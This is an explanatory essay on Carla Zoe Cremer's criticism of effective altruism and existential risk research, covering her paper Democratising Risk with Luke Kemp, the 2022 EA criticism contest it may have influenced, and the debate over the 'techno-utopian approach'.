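# Carla Zoe Cremer's influence on criticism of longtermism and existential risk research

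## Who is Carla Zoe Cremer, and what did she and Luke Kemp argue?

Carla Zoe Cremer is a researcher who has worked at Oxford and Cambridge on artificial intelligence, neuroscience and the risk of human extinction. She is known mainly for criticising effective altruism, a movement she once belonged to, and existential risk studies, a field she worked in. Her best-known work is *Democratising Risk*, a paper she and Luke Kemp released in December 2021.

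Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, with its own charities, research institutes and donors. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) traces its ideas to applied ethics, speculative technology and philanthropy. In 2009, two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, began asking people to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities.

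Many in the movement later turned to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism goes further, holding that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in our most important choices today. The usual argument is that far more people could live in the future than are alive now.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Existential risk studies (ERS) is research into what these risks are, what causes them and how to prevent them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first tried to formalise the concept in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

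Cremer joined EA groups in Munich, pledged a tenth of her income and became a public face of the movement in Germany, according to Linda Kinstler's 2022 article for 1843 magazine, *The good delusion*. She then became a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute. CERN's biographical page, *Cremer, Carla Zoe*, also lists an affiliation with the Cambridge centre and a doctorate in computational neuroscience at Oxford, due to start in autumn 2021 on a scholarship from the Future of Humanity Institute. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Carla Zoe Cremer*, she praised existential risk research as a field that took her ideas seriously and held nobody back from trying something new. Kemp was a researcher at the Cambridge centre.

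### The 2020 post on value-alignment

According to Kinstler, Cremer started to worry in 2019 that the movement's insularity was crippling its ability to help people. Friends shared her fear that secrecy and deference would lead to groupthink, but most would not say so in public. In July 2020 she made the case on the movement's online forum, in a post called "Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists".

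Members of the movement often described a colleague or a donor as "value-aligned". Cremer could find no public definition of the term, but took it to mean sharing most of the movement's values and methods, and even its diet and sense of humour. She granted that preferring value-aligned people made sense, because people who want to do the most good per pound will get more done if they don't keep debating the basics. But she argued that, in the longer run, a movement still unsure what "good" means will make mistakes and needs people who disagree strongly enough to find them.

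She then described how the preference could reinforce itself. Members already thought alike. In surveys of the movement from 2014 to 2019, between 64% and 81% favoured consequentialism (the view that outcomes alone make an act right or wrong), compared with about 23% of philosophers. A few central organisations handed out the money and the best jobs, and staff moved between grantmakers and the organisations they funded. Members also prized intelligence and deferred to leaders whom they thought cleverer than themselves. Anyone puzzled by a leader's decision had a reason to keep quiet, because objecting might only reveal that they had failed to understand it. Small criticisms were still welcome, but fundamental ones became risky to make, so leaders heard few of them and went on hiring and funding people who thought as they did.

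Cremer thought secrecy made this worse, because members trusted that private documents shared among leaders contained the reasons for the movement's priorities. Outside experts could not easily correct the group either, because members trusted one another more than they trusted outsiders.

Most of the evidence was Cremer's own experience between 2015 and 2020, as she said openly. The surveys show that members agreed about ethics to an unusual degree, but not why. Cremer acknowledged that one possible reason was that consequentialism is correct. She made modest requests of effective altruists: to define value-alignment, find out how much of it is useful, and treat the movement's ultimate goal as something nobody has found yet. Kinstler reports that the post was among the forum's most-read pieces that year, and that Cremer had by then stopped calling herself an effective altruist.

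In the post, Cremer also named some assumptions that members might hold without having examined them, including transhumanism and the value of technological progress. She did not examine these assumptions there, but in their paper, she and Kemp examined many of the assumptions behind existential risk research.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, ask how anyone should study human extinction when people disagree about which futures are good. They think the field has so far leaned on one answer, which they call the techno-utopian approach (TUA). It has three pillars. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed present human biological limits. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting everyone who will ever live. The remaining pillar is strong longtermism.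 They also state the approach more precisely, as three claims:

1. A future with the most advanced technology could contain enormous amounts of value in the utilitarian sense, particularly because posthuman lives would be more fulfilling.
2. Failing to realise that value, or losing the capacity to realise it, would be an existential catastrophe.
3. We have an overwhelming moral obligation to avoid such a catastrophe, including through exceptional actions.

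A calculation they take from Bostrom illustrates how the claims work together. Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will come to exist is worth 10⁵² lives. Reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then have an expected gain of 10³² lives. (Bostrom himself gives a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is far less than these inputs yield.) On either figure, saving a billion people today looks trivial by comparison.

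Cremer and Kemp call the TUA an "ideal type", a simplified model that no single author has to match in full. They point out that people can talk about capitalism even though capitalist countries differ. They find the approach most clearly expressed in three of Bostrom's papers, from 2002, 2003 and 2013, and see much of it in popular books such as Ord's *The Precipice*. Some readers of their drafts denied that the approach existed.

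### How values enter the measurement of risk

Before researchers can estimate an existential risk, they have to decide what would count as a catastrophe. Bostrom ties humanity's potential to "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. On that definition, a billion years in which people lived sustainably and as equals but made no major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this.

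Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition looks more neutral than Bostrom's because he leaves the content of that potential to a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion to be held once the risks are low. Cremer and Kemp object that this order cannot work, because nobody can tell which events threaten our potential, or when we are safe from them, without some idea of what that potential is. Ord also counts permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes, and calling a society a dystopia requires a moral view. Cremer and Kemp see an advantage in Bostrom's open commitment to transhumanism, because readers who know a researcher's values can take them into account.

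Cremer and Kemp concede that almost everybody would want to avoid extinction or a nuclear winter, whatever they think about the distant future. So their objection is weakest against research on, say, a pandemic that could kill everyone. It applies more to the other outcomes in the category, such as technological stagnation or a collapse without recovery, and to the question of how much people should give up now to prevent any of them.

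Cremer and Kemp propose separating "extinction ethics", which would examine how bad extinction would be and why, from "existential ethics", which would compare different forms of society and different futures. Scientists could then study global catastrophes and extinction risks without first settling either set of questions. Cremer and Kemp note that combining these subjects already causes mistakes, as when journalists repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe this century as the chance of extinction.

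Cremer and Kemp also think the field's models of risk are crude. Most of its texts assess separately whether each hazard on a list (engineered pandemics, AI, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids) could wipe out humanity. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, looks at hazards together with people's exposure to them, their vulnerability and the dangers of the response. Assessing hazards one by one tends to miss dangers that arise when they combine. For example, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet does not look like a global catastrophe by itself, but if a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long enough, the masked warming would arrive quickly, on top of the first disaster.

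For the same reason, Cremer and Kemp think "is climate change an existential risk?" is a poor question. They would instead ask how much a given process raises the overall likelihood of extinction, and by which plausible paths. In their view, asking whether something is an existential risk favours speculative dangers such as AI, because someone can always tell a complete story about how they kill everyone.

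### Who chooses, and what fear can justify

Cremer and Kemp call the TUA unrepresentative but say this does not make it false. They object to relying on one rare moral view when nobody knows which view is right. Their evidence does not fully support the claim that the view is rare. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, only some of whom can be total utilitarians, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them male. But philosophers are a poor guide to the public, and a survey of the association's members can't show how many other people would accept its ideas. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many would, so their claim is a reasonable guess.

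Cremer and Kemp make a stronger case about who does the research and who funds it. The main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors provide much of the money. The scholars also advise governments, so their values can affect people who never chose them.

The charge that the TUA could justify dangerous measures starts from the size of the stakes. If the future holds astronomical value, almost any act that protects it can seem justified. The approach also leaves few options for reducing the risk. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction at 0 to 0.05% per century, so nearly all the danger in his one-in-six estimate comes from human activity, above all new technology. Yet writers in this tradition tend to regard stopping a technology as infeasible, and giving up technological progress altogether as a catastrophe in itself. They favour differential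 technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp ask why steering the whole world's research so precisely should be easier than banning a technology. They point to the 1976 convention against military weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that area.

Cremer and Kemp's main example of where the reasoning can lead is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". He argues that if some future invention would by default devastate civilisation, preventing this might take worldwide surveillance, perhaps with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear. Bostrom presents this as a conditional, but Cremer and Kemp reply that he published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and that an autocrat could use it whatever Bostrom intended.

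Cremer and Kemp cite emergency powers as a precedent. In the United States, the threat of nuclear war helped give the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and greatly expanded official secrecy. This is good evidence that fear of catastrophe can concentrate power. It is weaker evidence against the TUA in particular, because the officials behind those changes were thinking about rival states and deterrence and didn't rely on total utilitarianism.

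### What they recommend, and what they do not claim

These complaints lead Cremer and Kemp to recommend that researchers separate the science of risk from the ethics, state their moral and empirical assumptions, and adopt the methods of climate science and disaster research. They also want a wider range of people and theories in the field. Above all, they want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on policies meant to reduce existential risk, and a wider public to approve them, because ordinary people will bear the consequences. They expect this to make judgements both better and fairer, citing theoretical work and computer simulations in which diverse groups solve problems more accurately than uniform ones. They also argue that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that voters should resist any plan that sacrifices them for a distant utopia.

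Cremer and Kemp call the study of extinction vital, and they do not want researchers to stop studying particular hazards or give up speculation entirely. They do not accuse most believers in the TUA of wanting to justify abhorrent acts. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, the forum post that accompanied the paper, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp did not hate longtermism, utilitarianism or transhumanism and agreed with some facets of each. The post also describes pressure on them not to publish.

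*Democratising Risk* came out again in September 2024 as a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). The argument is unchanged, but Cremer and Kemp reworded the definition of existential ethics so that it explicitly covers how societies should be structured in the present. The chapter also has a new opening box of highlights, which is slightly sharper than the text: the text describes the TUA as especially prone to dangerous responses, while the box states that the whole field "currently poses" a high level of such risk. The citation counts still date from May 2021 and the grant totals from December 2021, so the chapter offers no new evidence that the TUA still dominated the field in 2024.

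### Two grades of evidence for influence

Similar arguments were already in print when the paper appeared. Émile Torres, another former member of the movement, had attacked longtermism in July 2021 in the Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, and Cremer and Kemp cite Torres on how the TUA could excuse almost any action. A later critic who makes the same point might have taken it from Torres or from Cremer and Kemp, or reached it independently. Criticism with no demonstrated link to Cremer and Kemp therefore counts as parallel criticism.

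Influence is documented only when a later text or person cites, links to or credits the earlier work. The forum post *What actually is “value-alignment”?* clearly credits Cremer, as it lists proposed reforms and italicizes those its writers took from her list. Links alone are weaker evidence. The forum page for Cremer's companion post lists 27 later posts and comments that link to it, including a round-up of the month's news.

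The test will also miss some influence. Cremer wrote that some members of the movement privately agreed with the paper's arguments and asked her and Kemp not to connect their names with the arguments.

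## Did her criticism lead to the 2022 criticism contest?

### Pressure not to publish

*Democratising Risk* came out in December 2021 in its 28th version. Cremer and Kemp had picked about half of its more than 20 reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. In the accompanying forum post, Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper the two had ever written. Many reviewers disagreed politely and improved the arguments. Others accused the pair of bad intentions and poor scholarship, and some tried to stop publication.

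According to Cremer and Kemp, the people who tried to stop their paper were often senior scholars in the field, and most were afraid of offending funders. They warned in private that anyone who criticised the movement's central figures might lose funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped to create. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether this fear was warranted, but they thought it did harm either way, because a field whose members are afraid to criticise is not free.

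Cremer gave more detail in an essay for Vox, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). Some of those who urged the pair not to publish thought the institutes they worked for might vanish. Others objected to the word "elitist", or complained that the paper wasn't "loving enough".

Several funders replied under the forum post, and none backed the scholars' warning. A grantmaker whom other commenters called Nick wrote that such criticism would not be a "black mark" in any funding decision he made. Someone from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had issued the warning did not speak for the foundation. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants within the movement, said the organization was interested in paying for critiques of popular ideas.

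William MacAskill, the movement's co-founder, made the most concrete offer. He was on holiday and had only skimmed the paper, but he apologised for what its authors had gone through and said he was keen to fund in-depth "red team" work. Red teaming means looking for the strongest case against a plan or belief, whether or not one accepts that case. MacAskill wanted people to red-team effective altruism, longtermism, strong longtermism and the practical conclusions that others had drawn from them. He gave his email address and promised to try to consider any suggestions by the end of January.

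These replies are good evidence of what funders would promise in public, but not of how they would treat a critic's next application. One commenter asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined", and nobody has settled that. In the post, Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute, but did not mention losing a grant. Cremer still had her doctoral funding from the Future of Humanity Institute in November 2022, according to *The good delusion*, although she had won it before the paper came out. But she later quoted a private message from someone who believed they had lost funding for speaking up. The commenter who asked about the threat also argued that funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments. Others objected strongly, and the commenter denied that this was a reason to cut anyone's funding over *Democratising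 Risk*. A nervous junior researcher reading this exchange might still not have felt reassured.

### From MacAskill's offer to the contest

On 9 January 2022 Joshua Monrad, a colleague of Cremer's at the Future of Humanity Institute, posted an essay called "Rowing and Steering the Effective Altruism Movement" on the forum. He borrowed the metaphor from Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, who had compared the world to a ship. Monrad used "rowing" to mean giving the movement more members, money and powerful allies, and "steering" to mean questioning its aims and improving how it makes decisions. He thought the movement was neglecting steering, and that steering would get harder as the movement grew. He also knew a handful of people who had left after hundreds of hours of work because they no longer trusted its direction.

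Cremer clearly influenced Monrad's essay. He thanked her and others for conversations and feedback that had significantly improved it. He called her 2020 case against value-alignment "exceptionally compelling" and used it to illustrate the danger of settling too early on one narrow view of where the movement should go. He also linked to her December post.

Monrad's proposals included forum prizes for good-faith critiques, a permanent red team of two to four people at the Centre for Effective Altruism (the movement's central coordinating body), and a yearly review of whether anyone had acted on the criticism. He also wanted funders to support people who would criticise the movement on their own terms, and mentioned "two promising first steps". These were probably the offers that MacAskill and the head of EA Funds had just made under Cremer's post.

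On 25 March, Monrad announced a hope to run a contest with Lizka Vaintrob, who looked after the forum's content at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (2022), the three wrote that good criticism was probably in short supply relative to its value, and referred readers to Monrad's January essay for more. There is therefore a documented link between Cremer and the contest. She influenced Monrad's essay, and Monrad then helped to organise the contest and cited the essay as a reason for it.

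But only one person connects her criticism to the contest, and the organisers had other sources. They cited a list of project ideas by Moorhouse for the idea of a contest. They also recommended a post by Linch Zhang that suggested red-teaming papers as a training exercise. The post dates from June 2021, six months before *Democratising Risk* came out, according to the forum's encyclopedia entry *Red teaming*. The same entry lists a February 2022 proposal for red-teaming fellowships. A separate organisation, Training for Good, had just announced a "Red Team Challenge", and the organisers compared their own plan to a creative writing contest from the year before. Several people in the movement were evidently already considering similar ideas, and MacAskill may have picked up the term "red team" from them.

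Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) published the full announcement, *Announcing a contest*, on 1 June. They explained their reasons at length without mentioning Cremer, Kemp or the paper. They worried about a culture of "over-deference", and quoted a talk in which MacAskill warned against a movement where people have to believe certain things to get funding. Cremer had made both points in 2020, and MacAskill had known of her criticism since at least December. But neither he nor the organisers credited her, and plenty of other people could have had the same worries.

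Vaintrob and Moorhouse published a companion guide on the same day, *Resource for criticisms and red teaming* (2022). It recommends dozens of critiques and guides to writing them, none by Cremer. Its closest connection to her is a link to the forum's topic page on criticism of longtermism and existential risk studies. Her name is also missing under the contest announcement, though a reader's comment there lists her 2020 post. The organisers also suggested that entrants look at Monrad's *Four categories of effective altruism critiques* (2022), which links to her December post.

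It seems unlikely that the organisers were hiding who had influenced them, because Monrad had been open about who had influenced him. On 27 March, two days after the pre-announcement, he updated his January essay with a reading list that included both the planned contest and Cremer's post on value-alignment.

Cremer may also have influenced the contest more directly, through MacAskill. She met him in February 2022 to propose reforms, and Linda Kinstler reports in *The good delusion* that he told her he wanted to support more critical work. Kinstler then writes that the movement "subsequently" established the contest, which gives the order of events but not a cause. The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, through a regranting programme that let people outside the fund recommend or make grants. MacAskill was part of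 the fund's team, but the organisers named only the programme and not the person who approved the money, so it is unclear whether he was involved.

Cremer's criticism probably helped lead to the contest, mainly through its effect on Monrad. But there were many similar plans around, so something like the contest might well have happened without her.

### What the judges rewarded

The judges were to consider how far an entry had changed their minds about something important. The organisers listed seven criteria. An entry should be critical or questioning, deal with something important, and suggest a realistic change where possible. It should also be open about its evidence and its author's confidence, take account of existing replies, offer something new, and focus on a few arguments. Entrants did not have to meet every criterion, and someone who checked a claim and found it correct could still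 win.

*Democratising Risk* was ineligible for the contest, which only accepted work from 25 March 2022 onwards. It would also have had trouble meeting the last criterion, since even some sympathetic forum readers thought it covered too much.

The panel originally had ten members, including staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and a scholar from the Future of Humanity Institute, as well as an independent blogger and several researchers. At least two judges read each entry, nobody had a veto, and judges with a conflict of interest were supposed to step aside. One reader complained that the movement was judging its own trial. An organiser had already explained that insiders would show that the big organisations took the contest seriously, and that they knew enough about the movement to spot which criticisms it had underrated. Choosing insiders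 is a sensible way to find errors in a grantmaker's spreadsheet, but it works less well for deciding whether the grantmaker should have so much power.

The organisers set aside $100,000 for prizes, with top prizes of $20,000, second prizes of $5,000 and honourable mentions of $1,000. They said they might also award a separate $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course very significantly. They received 341 submissions by the deadline and disqualified about 45, mostly for being too old. On 1 October they announced $120,000 in prizes for 31 entries, but they did not award the separate $100,000.

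The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two entries about the cost-effectiveness models of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Bates rebuilt GiveWell's model and found that it lacked a proper analysis of uncertainty. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of an influential forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. The remaining top prize went to Lukas Gloor for an essay on population ethics, the ethics of decisions that affect who will exist. Gloor's essay has the most in common with *Democratising Risk* because it does without an objective ranking of outcomes, such as total utilitarianism.

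Several smaller prizes went to work on subjects that Cremer and Kemp had also covered. David Thorstad modelled what someone has to assume about the future to conclude that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable. Richard Pettigrew examined what happens to the case for longtermism if people are averse to risk, and Jan Kulveit listed ways in which money can make things worse. None of the winning entries appears among the forum posts recorded as linking to Cremer's December post. This doesn't rule out influence, since a winner could have cited the paper directly or her 2020 post, but without a demonstrated link these entries count as parallel criticism. Going by the organisers' summaries, no winner called for breaking up the big funders or letting the public decide on policies against existential risk.

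Entries closer to Cremer's concerns did less well. One looked at who holds power in the movement, using how GiveWell weighs different moral outcomes as a case study, and recommended more democratic decisions about ethics. A left-leaning judge thought it deserved at least $5,000, but it won nothing. Another judge praised *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), which discusses how the field should define itself as a community, a science and a project for change, but it didn't win either.

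The entry that later attracted the most interest was *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, by the pseudonymous writer sven_rone. It argued that a movement so dependent on very rich donors has an incentive to adopt views that suit them. The main example was Bankman-Fried, whom the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had covered very favourably while he was a major donor to the movement. One judge was unsure whether to highlight the entry but did so because the risk seemed important. It won no prize. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, a reader who had looked up the entry pointed out that it had not predicted the fraud. However, sven_rone had called for more scepticism about Bankman-Fried while his own fund was paying for the contest. Cremer and Kemp had previously complained about dependence on a few donors, but there is no sign that sven_rone got the idea from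 them.

### What the contest changed

The organisers anticipated the charge that the contest was only for show. They wrote that it was not about making the movement "look open-minded", and that critiques matter only if they lead to actual changes. They also had a good argument for paying critics. A business that makes something nobody wants will eventually run out of money, but a charity can keep raising funds without achieving much, so it needs someone to check its work. Payment gives people a reason to do this, since checking is dull and brings little recognition.

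In her essay for Vox, Cremer wrote that effective altruists had congratulated themselves on the contest and posted 253 comments about *Democratising Risk*, but had changed nothing that mattered.

Taken literally, this is too harsh. One entry that received an honourable mention argued that GiveWell had overestimated deworming programmes because it had not allowed for their benefits fading over time. GiveWell agreed that this would lower its estimate, and said that making the change earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. Its authors might have written the critique without the prospect of $1,000. GiveWell also started its own contest for critiques of its analyses.

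Cremer wanted to change who held power. In her December post, she had asked the movement to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistleblowers, make funding decisions transparent and give ordinary members some control over grants. She had also asked funders to pay for critical work, which the contest did for one summer. The contest's organisers could not make the other changes because they ran none of the big funds.

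The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the problem was the design of the contest. His entry, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (July 2022), praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, then listed 21 unstated assumptions that he thought the movement was making, based on the contest announcement. Looking back on the entry, he later wrote that effective altruists want criticism in "narrow friendly ways" and discourage real challenges to their core ideas. The judges gave him an honourable mention, though many of them disagreed with him. Mowshowitz felt that this in a sense proved his point, but doubted that he had changed any minds.

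The results support him only in part. Gloor's essay challenged basic assumptions, and the physicist Michael Nielsen won $5,000 for a broad critique of the whole movement. Nielsen described a habit he called "EA judo", in which effective altruists answer a valid objection by saying that it will help them do good more effectively, so the objection strengthens the movement. But one judge suspected that the more an entry questioned the movement's foundations, the less likely it was to recommend a clear action. If so, a contest that rewards practical recommendations will tend to favour narrower work, even if its judges are open-minded.

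Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, took the opposite view to Mowshowitz. In a follow-up read out on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he said he thought sweeping criticism was easier to welcome than specific criticism, because nobody in particular has to act on it. He contrasted this with the claim that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off attacks on their basic assumptions. Cremer's experience fits Alexander's view better. Funders were quick to welcome a paper that attacked the foundations of existential risk research, but by her account nobody adopted any of the specific reforms she proposed.

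## Do the objections to the term "techno-utopian approach" hold?

Many readers thought *Democratising Risk* was wrong, or at least unfair to the people it criticised, though funders may have welcomed it. Readers argued about it in the comments under Cremer and Kemp's forum post. Cremer replied to some of them and posted answers to questions reviewers had asked about earlier drafts.

### Does the approach exist, and does it dominate the field?

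Some reviewers had told Cremer and Kemp that there was no techno-utopian approach (TUA), or that if there was, it certainly wasn't dominant. The first objection is hard to maintain, since even Rubi Hudson, who thought their paper poorly argued, called its description of the TUA accurate (*All of Rubi J. Hudson's Comments + Replies*).

Cremer and Kemp's defence, that the TUA is an ideal type which texts can match in part, also has a drawback. The more loosely a text may match, the easier it is to show that the approach is everywhere, and the less we learn about what anyone believes. Someone can use Bostrom's definition of existential risk, for example, without accepting total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept in a footnote that their criticisms apply to a publication only where it relies on the element they criticise.

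Their evidence that the approach is dominant is weaker. In May 2021 Cremer and Kemp found 1,046 Google Scholar citations for two of Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, and 24 for a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues, which proposed studying hazards together with vulnerability and exposure. Cremer and Kemp called the comparison imperfect, and age explains much of the gap. Bostrom's papers had been out for a combined total of about 27 years and Liu's for about three, so the ratio falls from 44 to 1 in total citations to roughly 5 to 1 in citations per year in print. People also cite papers they disagree with, as Cremer and Kemp did.

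The books are better evidence. Cremer and Kemp see the TUA in almost every work on existential risk that the public has heard of, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. But famous books are a poor guide to what ordinary researchers think. One commenter had worked on these risks for five or six years, after working on patient safety and public health, and had never felt drawn to strong longtermism or transhumanism. This person saw extinction as the limiting case of ordinary risk and was surprised to see the TUA described as the field's paradigm.

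*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, SJ Beard and Torres's history of existential risk studies, also complicates the claim. It divides the field into three waves, or research paradigms, and describes only the first as built on a transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. Cremer and Kemp, by contrast, wrote that there still seemed to be no coherent alternative to the TUA. The two chapters are adjacent in the same 2024 anthology. Cremer and Kemp's chapter is inconsistent on this point. Its opening highlights describe the TUA as "currently" dominating the field, but the abstract on the publisher's page uses "historically", which the evidence supports.

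Another commenter refused to use the term because "utopian" sounds derogatory and misrepresents how optimistic these researchers are. Many of them do think new technology could kill everyone. But Cremer and Kemp are describing the future the researchers hope for, not the one they expect. "Utopian" seems a reasonable word for a vision of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated minds, which is one of Bostrom's figures.

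### Would weaker views lead to the same priorities?

A commenter who makes grant recommendations thought that people could reach the TUA's conclusions without its three pillars, by believing only that the future could contain substantially more value than the present and that we have a duty to safeguard it. The commenter's example was someone with no interest in transhumanism who wants 8 billion ordinary humans to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and who gives future generations 1% of the weight of the current one.

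If each person lives for 80 years, that is 1,250 successive populations of 8 billion, or 10 trillion lives. Weighted at 1%, those lives still count as 100 billion, over twelve times today's population. The commenter concluded that this person would, for many practical purposes, make the same decisions as a believer in the TUA.

This gives a strong reason to prevent extinction, since cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a billion weighted lives, even without any posthumans or space colonies. But the two views lead to different conclusions when the probabilities get very small. On Cremer and Kemp's version of Bostrom's calculation, reducing the risk by 10⁻²⁰ has an expected gain of 10³² lives, which would outweigh almost anything. For the moderate in the example, the same reduction is worth a billionth of one life.

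They also disagree about what a catastrophe is. The moderate's ideal is a future in which unmodified humans live contentedly on Earth for 100,000 years. But that future would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition if those humans never reached technological maturity. The moderate therefore has no reason to take risks now to avoid stagnation.

Even the modest version in the example also depends on the hopeful assumption that humanity, having survived the present danger, will stay fairly safe. If every century instead carried a one-in-six chance of extinction, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries, with some 50 billion lives in them. At 1% weight, these would count as 500 million, a sixteenth of today's population.

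Neither author answered this comment directly. In the posted answers, Cremer and Kemp wrote that longtermism need not be techno-utopian in theory, but that most longtermists are in practice, and that they were longtermists of another kind. In the paper, they argue that many moral views give reasons to worry about extinction, but not to believe that nearly all value lies in the far future. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born.

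The commenter was therefore right that the pillars are separable. Another reader made the same point, noting that Cremer and Kemp overlook longtermists whose main aim is to reduce future suffering. But separating the pillars helps Cremer and Kemp too, since they want researchers to study extinction without first accepting a whole philosophy. Their paper also had a documented influence on one reader, the commenter who mentioned the 8 billion people. After reading it, this person put less weight on technological determinism (the belief that technology will advance whatever people decide) and thought the field might do better to replace "existential risk" with more precise terms such as "extinction risk".

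### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom argues that extreme surveillance and stronger global governance might be needed if his hypothesis is true, but he does not claim to know that it is. Cremer and Kemp wrote that the hypothesis "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems". A commenter objected that this turns a conditional argument into a recommendation, and quoted a long passage in which Bostrom discusses the dangers. Bostrom writes that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and that political progress might end for good if the wrong group captured a world government.

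Cremer replied that what matters is how readers take Bostrom's work and who those readers are, not whether he was speculating or wanted to build such a system. He had published the idea in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views, on Sam Harris's podcast and in the magazine Aeon. The Aeon article ends by telling anyone with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes there might be the only way to stabilise civilisation.

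The commenter is right about what Bostrom argued. The sentence in the paper leaves out the "if", and a footnote conceding that some people read him as merely speculating only partly corrects this. It would have been fairer, and just as critical, to acknowledge his caveats and then argue that he takes the dangers too lightly, as the commenter suggested.

Cremer's separate point about readers is reasonable, because an argument for total surveillance can do harm even if its author never endorses the premise. She showed that Bostrom sought a large audience, but in the exchange she gave no example of an official who had acted on the idea. She had also just asked the movement to stop treating everything as hazardous information, yet her standard relies on the usual reason for keeping ideas secret, which is worry about what the wrong reader might do with them. Another commenter noticed this tension.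 Cremer would presumably answer that she wanted to criticise Bostrom's choices, not silence him, as she also wrote that everyone should be allowed to put out their ideas.

One of her supporters proposed a rule that in such cases, authors should either write bold, speculative philosophy and label it clearly, or write for policymakers and take great care over misuse. By that rule, Bostrom's six sentences about the dangers were too few, and he should have dealt with the history of totalitarian surveillance.

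In response to the charge that the TUA can excuse terrible acts, John G. Halstead argued that any view that ranks problems by size could do the same. For example, he said, concern for animals could justify terrorism, because people kill billions of animals every year. Another commenter listed writings from 2008 onwards in which people in or near the movement had warned against breaking ordinary moral rules for the greater good. But as a third commenter said, there is a difference of degree. Longtermists deal in numbers many orders of magnitude larger, and the larger the number, the harder it is for such warnings to outweigh it.

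### Too many topics, too few counterarguments

Hudson complained that Cremer and Kemp had tried to cover too much at once and often asserted their case with only a citation or two. Hudson was most annoyed by their treatment of differential technological development (favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones), which Cremer and Kemp doubted was more feasible than outright bans. Hudson asked whether none of their 20-odd reviewers had been able to make the case for it.

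Cremer acknowledged that there were arguments for the policy, but said there was little peer-reviewed evidence to justify making it a cornerstone of work on existential risk. She said that she and Kemp were listing open questions, not arguing against the TUA, and that people should read the paper rather like a research agenda. She added that a critique of the whole approach had to be broad, and that answering every possible counterargument would have made it broader still. According to Cremer, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had read a draft, wanted two conflicting changes, a focus on one section and a comparison of the TUA with the alternatives.

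Hudson replied that pointing out unanswered questions and mistaken assumptions is how one argues against something, and that the request was only for answers to the most obvious counterarguments. Hudson's position is stronger. In their introduction, Cremer and Kemp call the TUA "too morally unrepresentative, methodologically flawed, and risky an approach to rely on". Since they give a verdict on the approach, readers could fairly expect them to consider the other side.

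Other commenters gave some of the missing arguments. New technology brings such large economic and military advantages that rival powers are unlikely to give it up without global coordination. A moratorium on research also needs enforcement, which restricts people's freedom and may require some of the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp fear. But a government that wants better vaccines can simply pay for them.

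Cremer and Kemp's main evidence that bans can work is the 1976 convention on weather modification. A reader who checked their source found that it also describes serious technical obstacles to weather modification, so the convention may have prevented little. The reader also doubted that one such case is good evidence about AI or biotechnology, where the economic incentives are far stronger.

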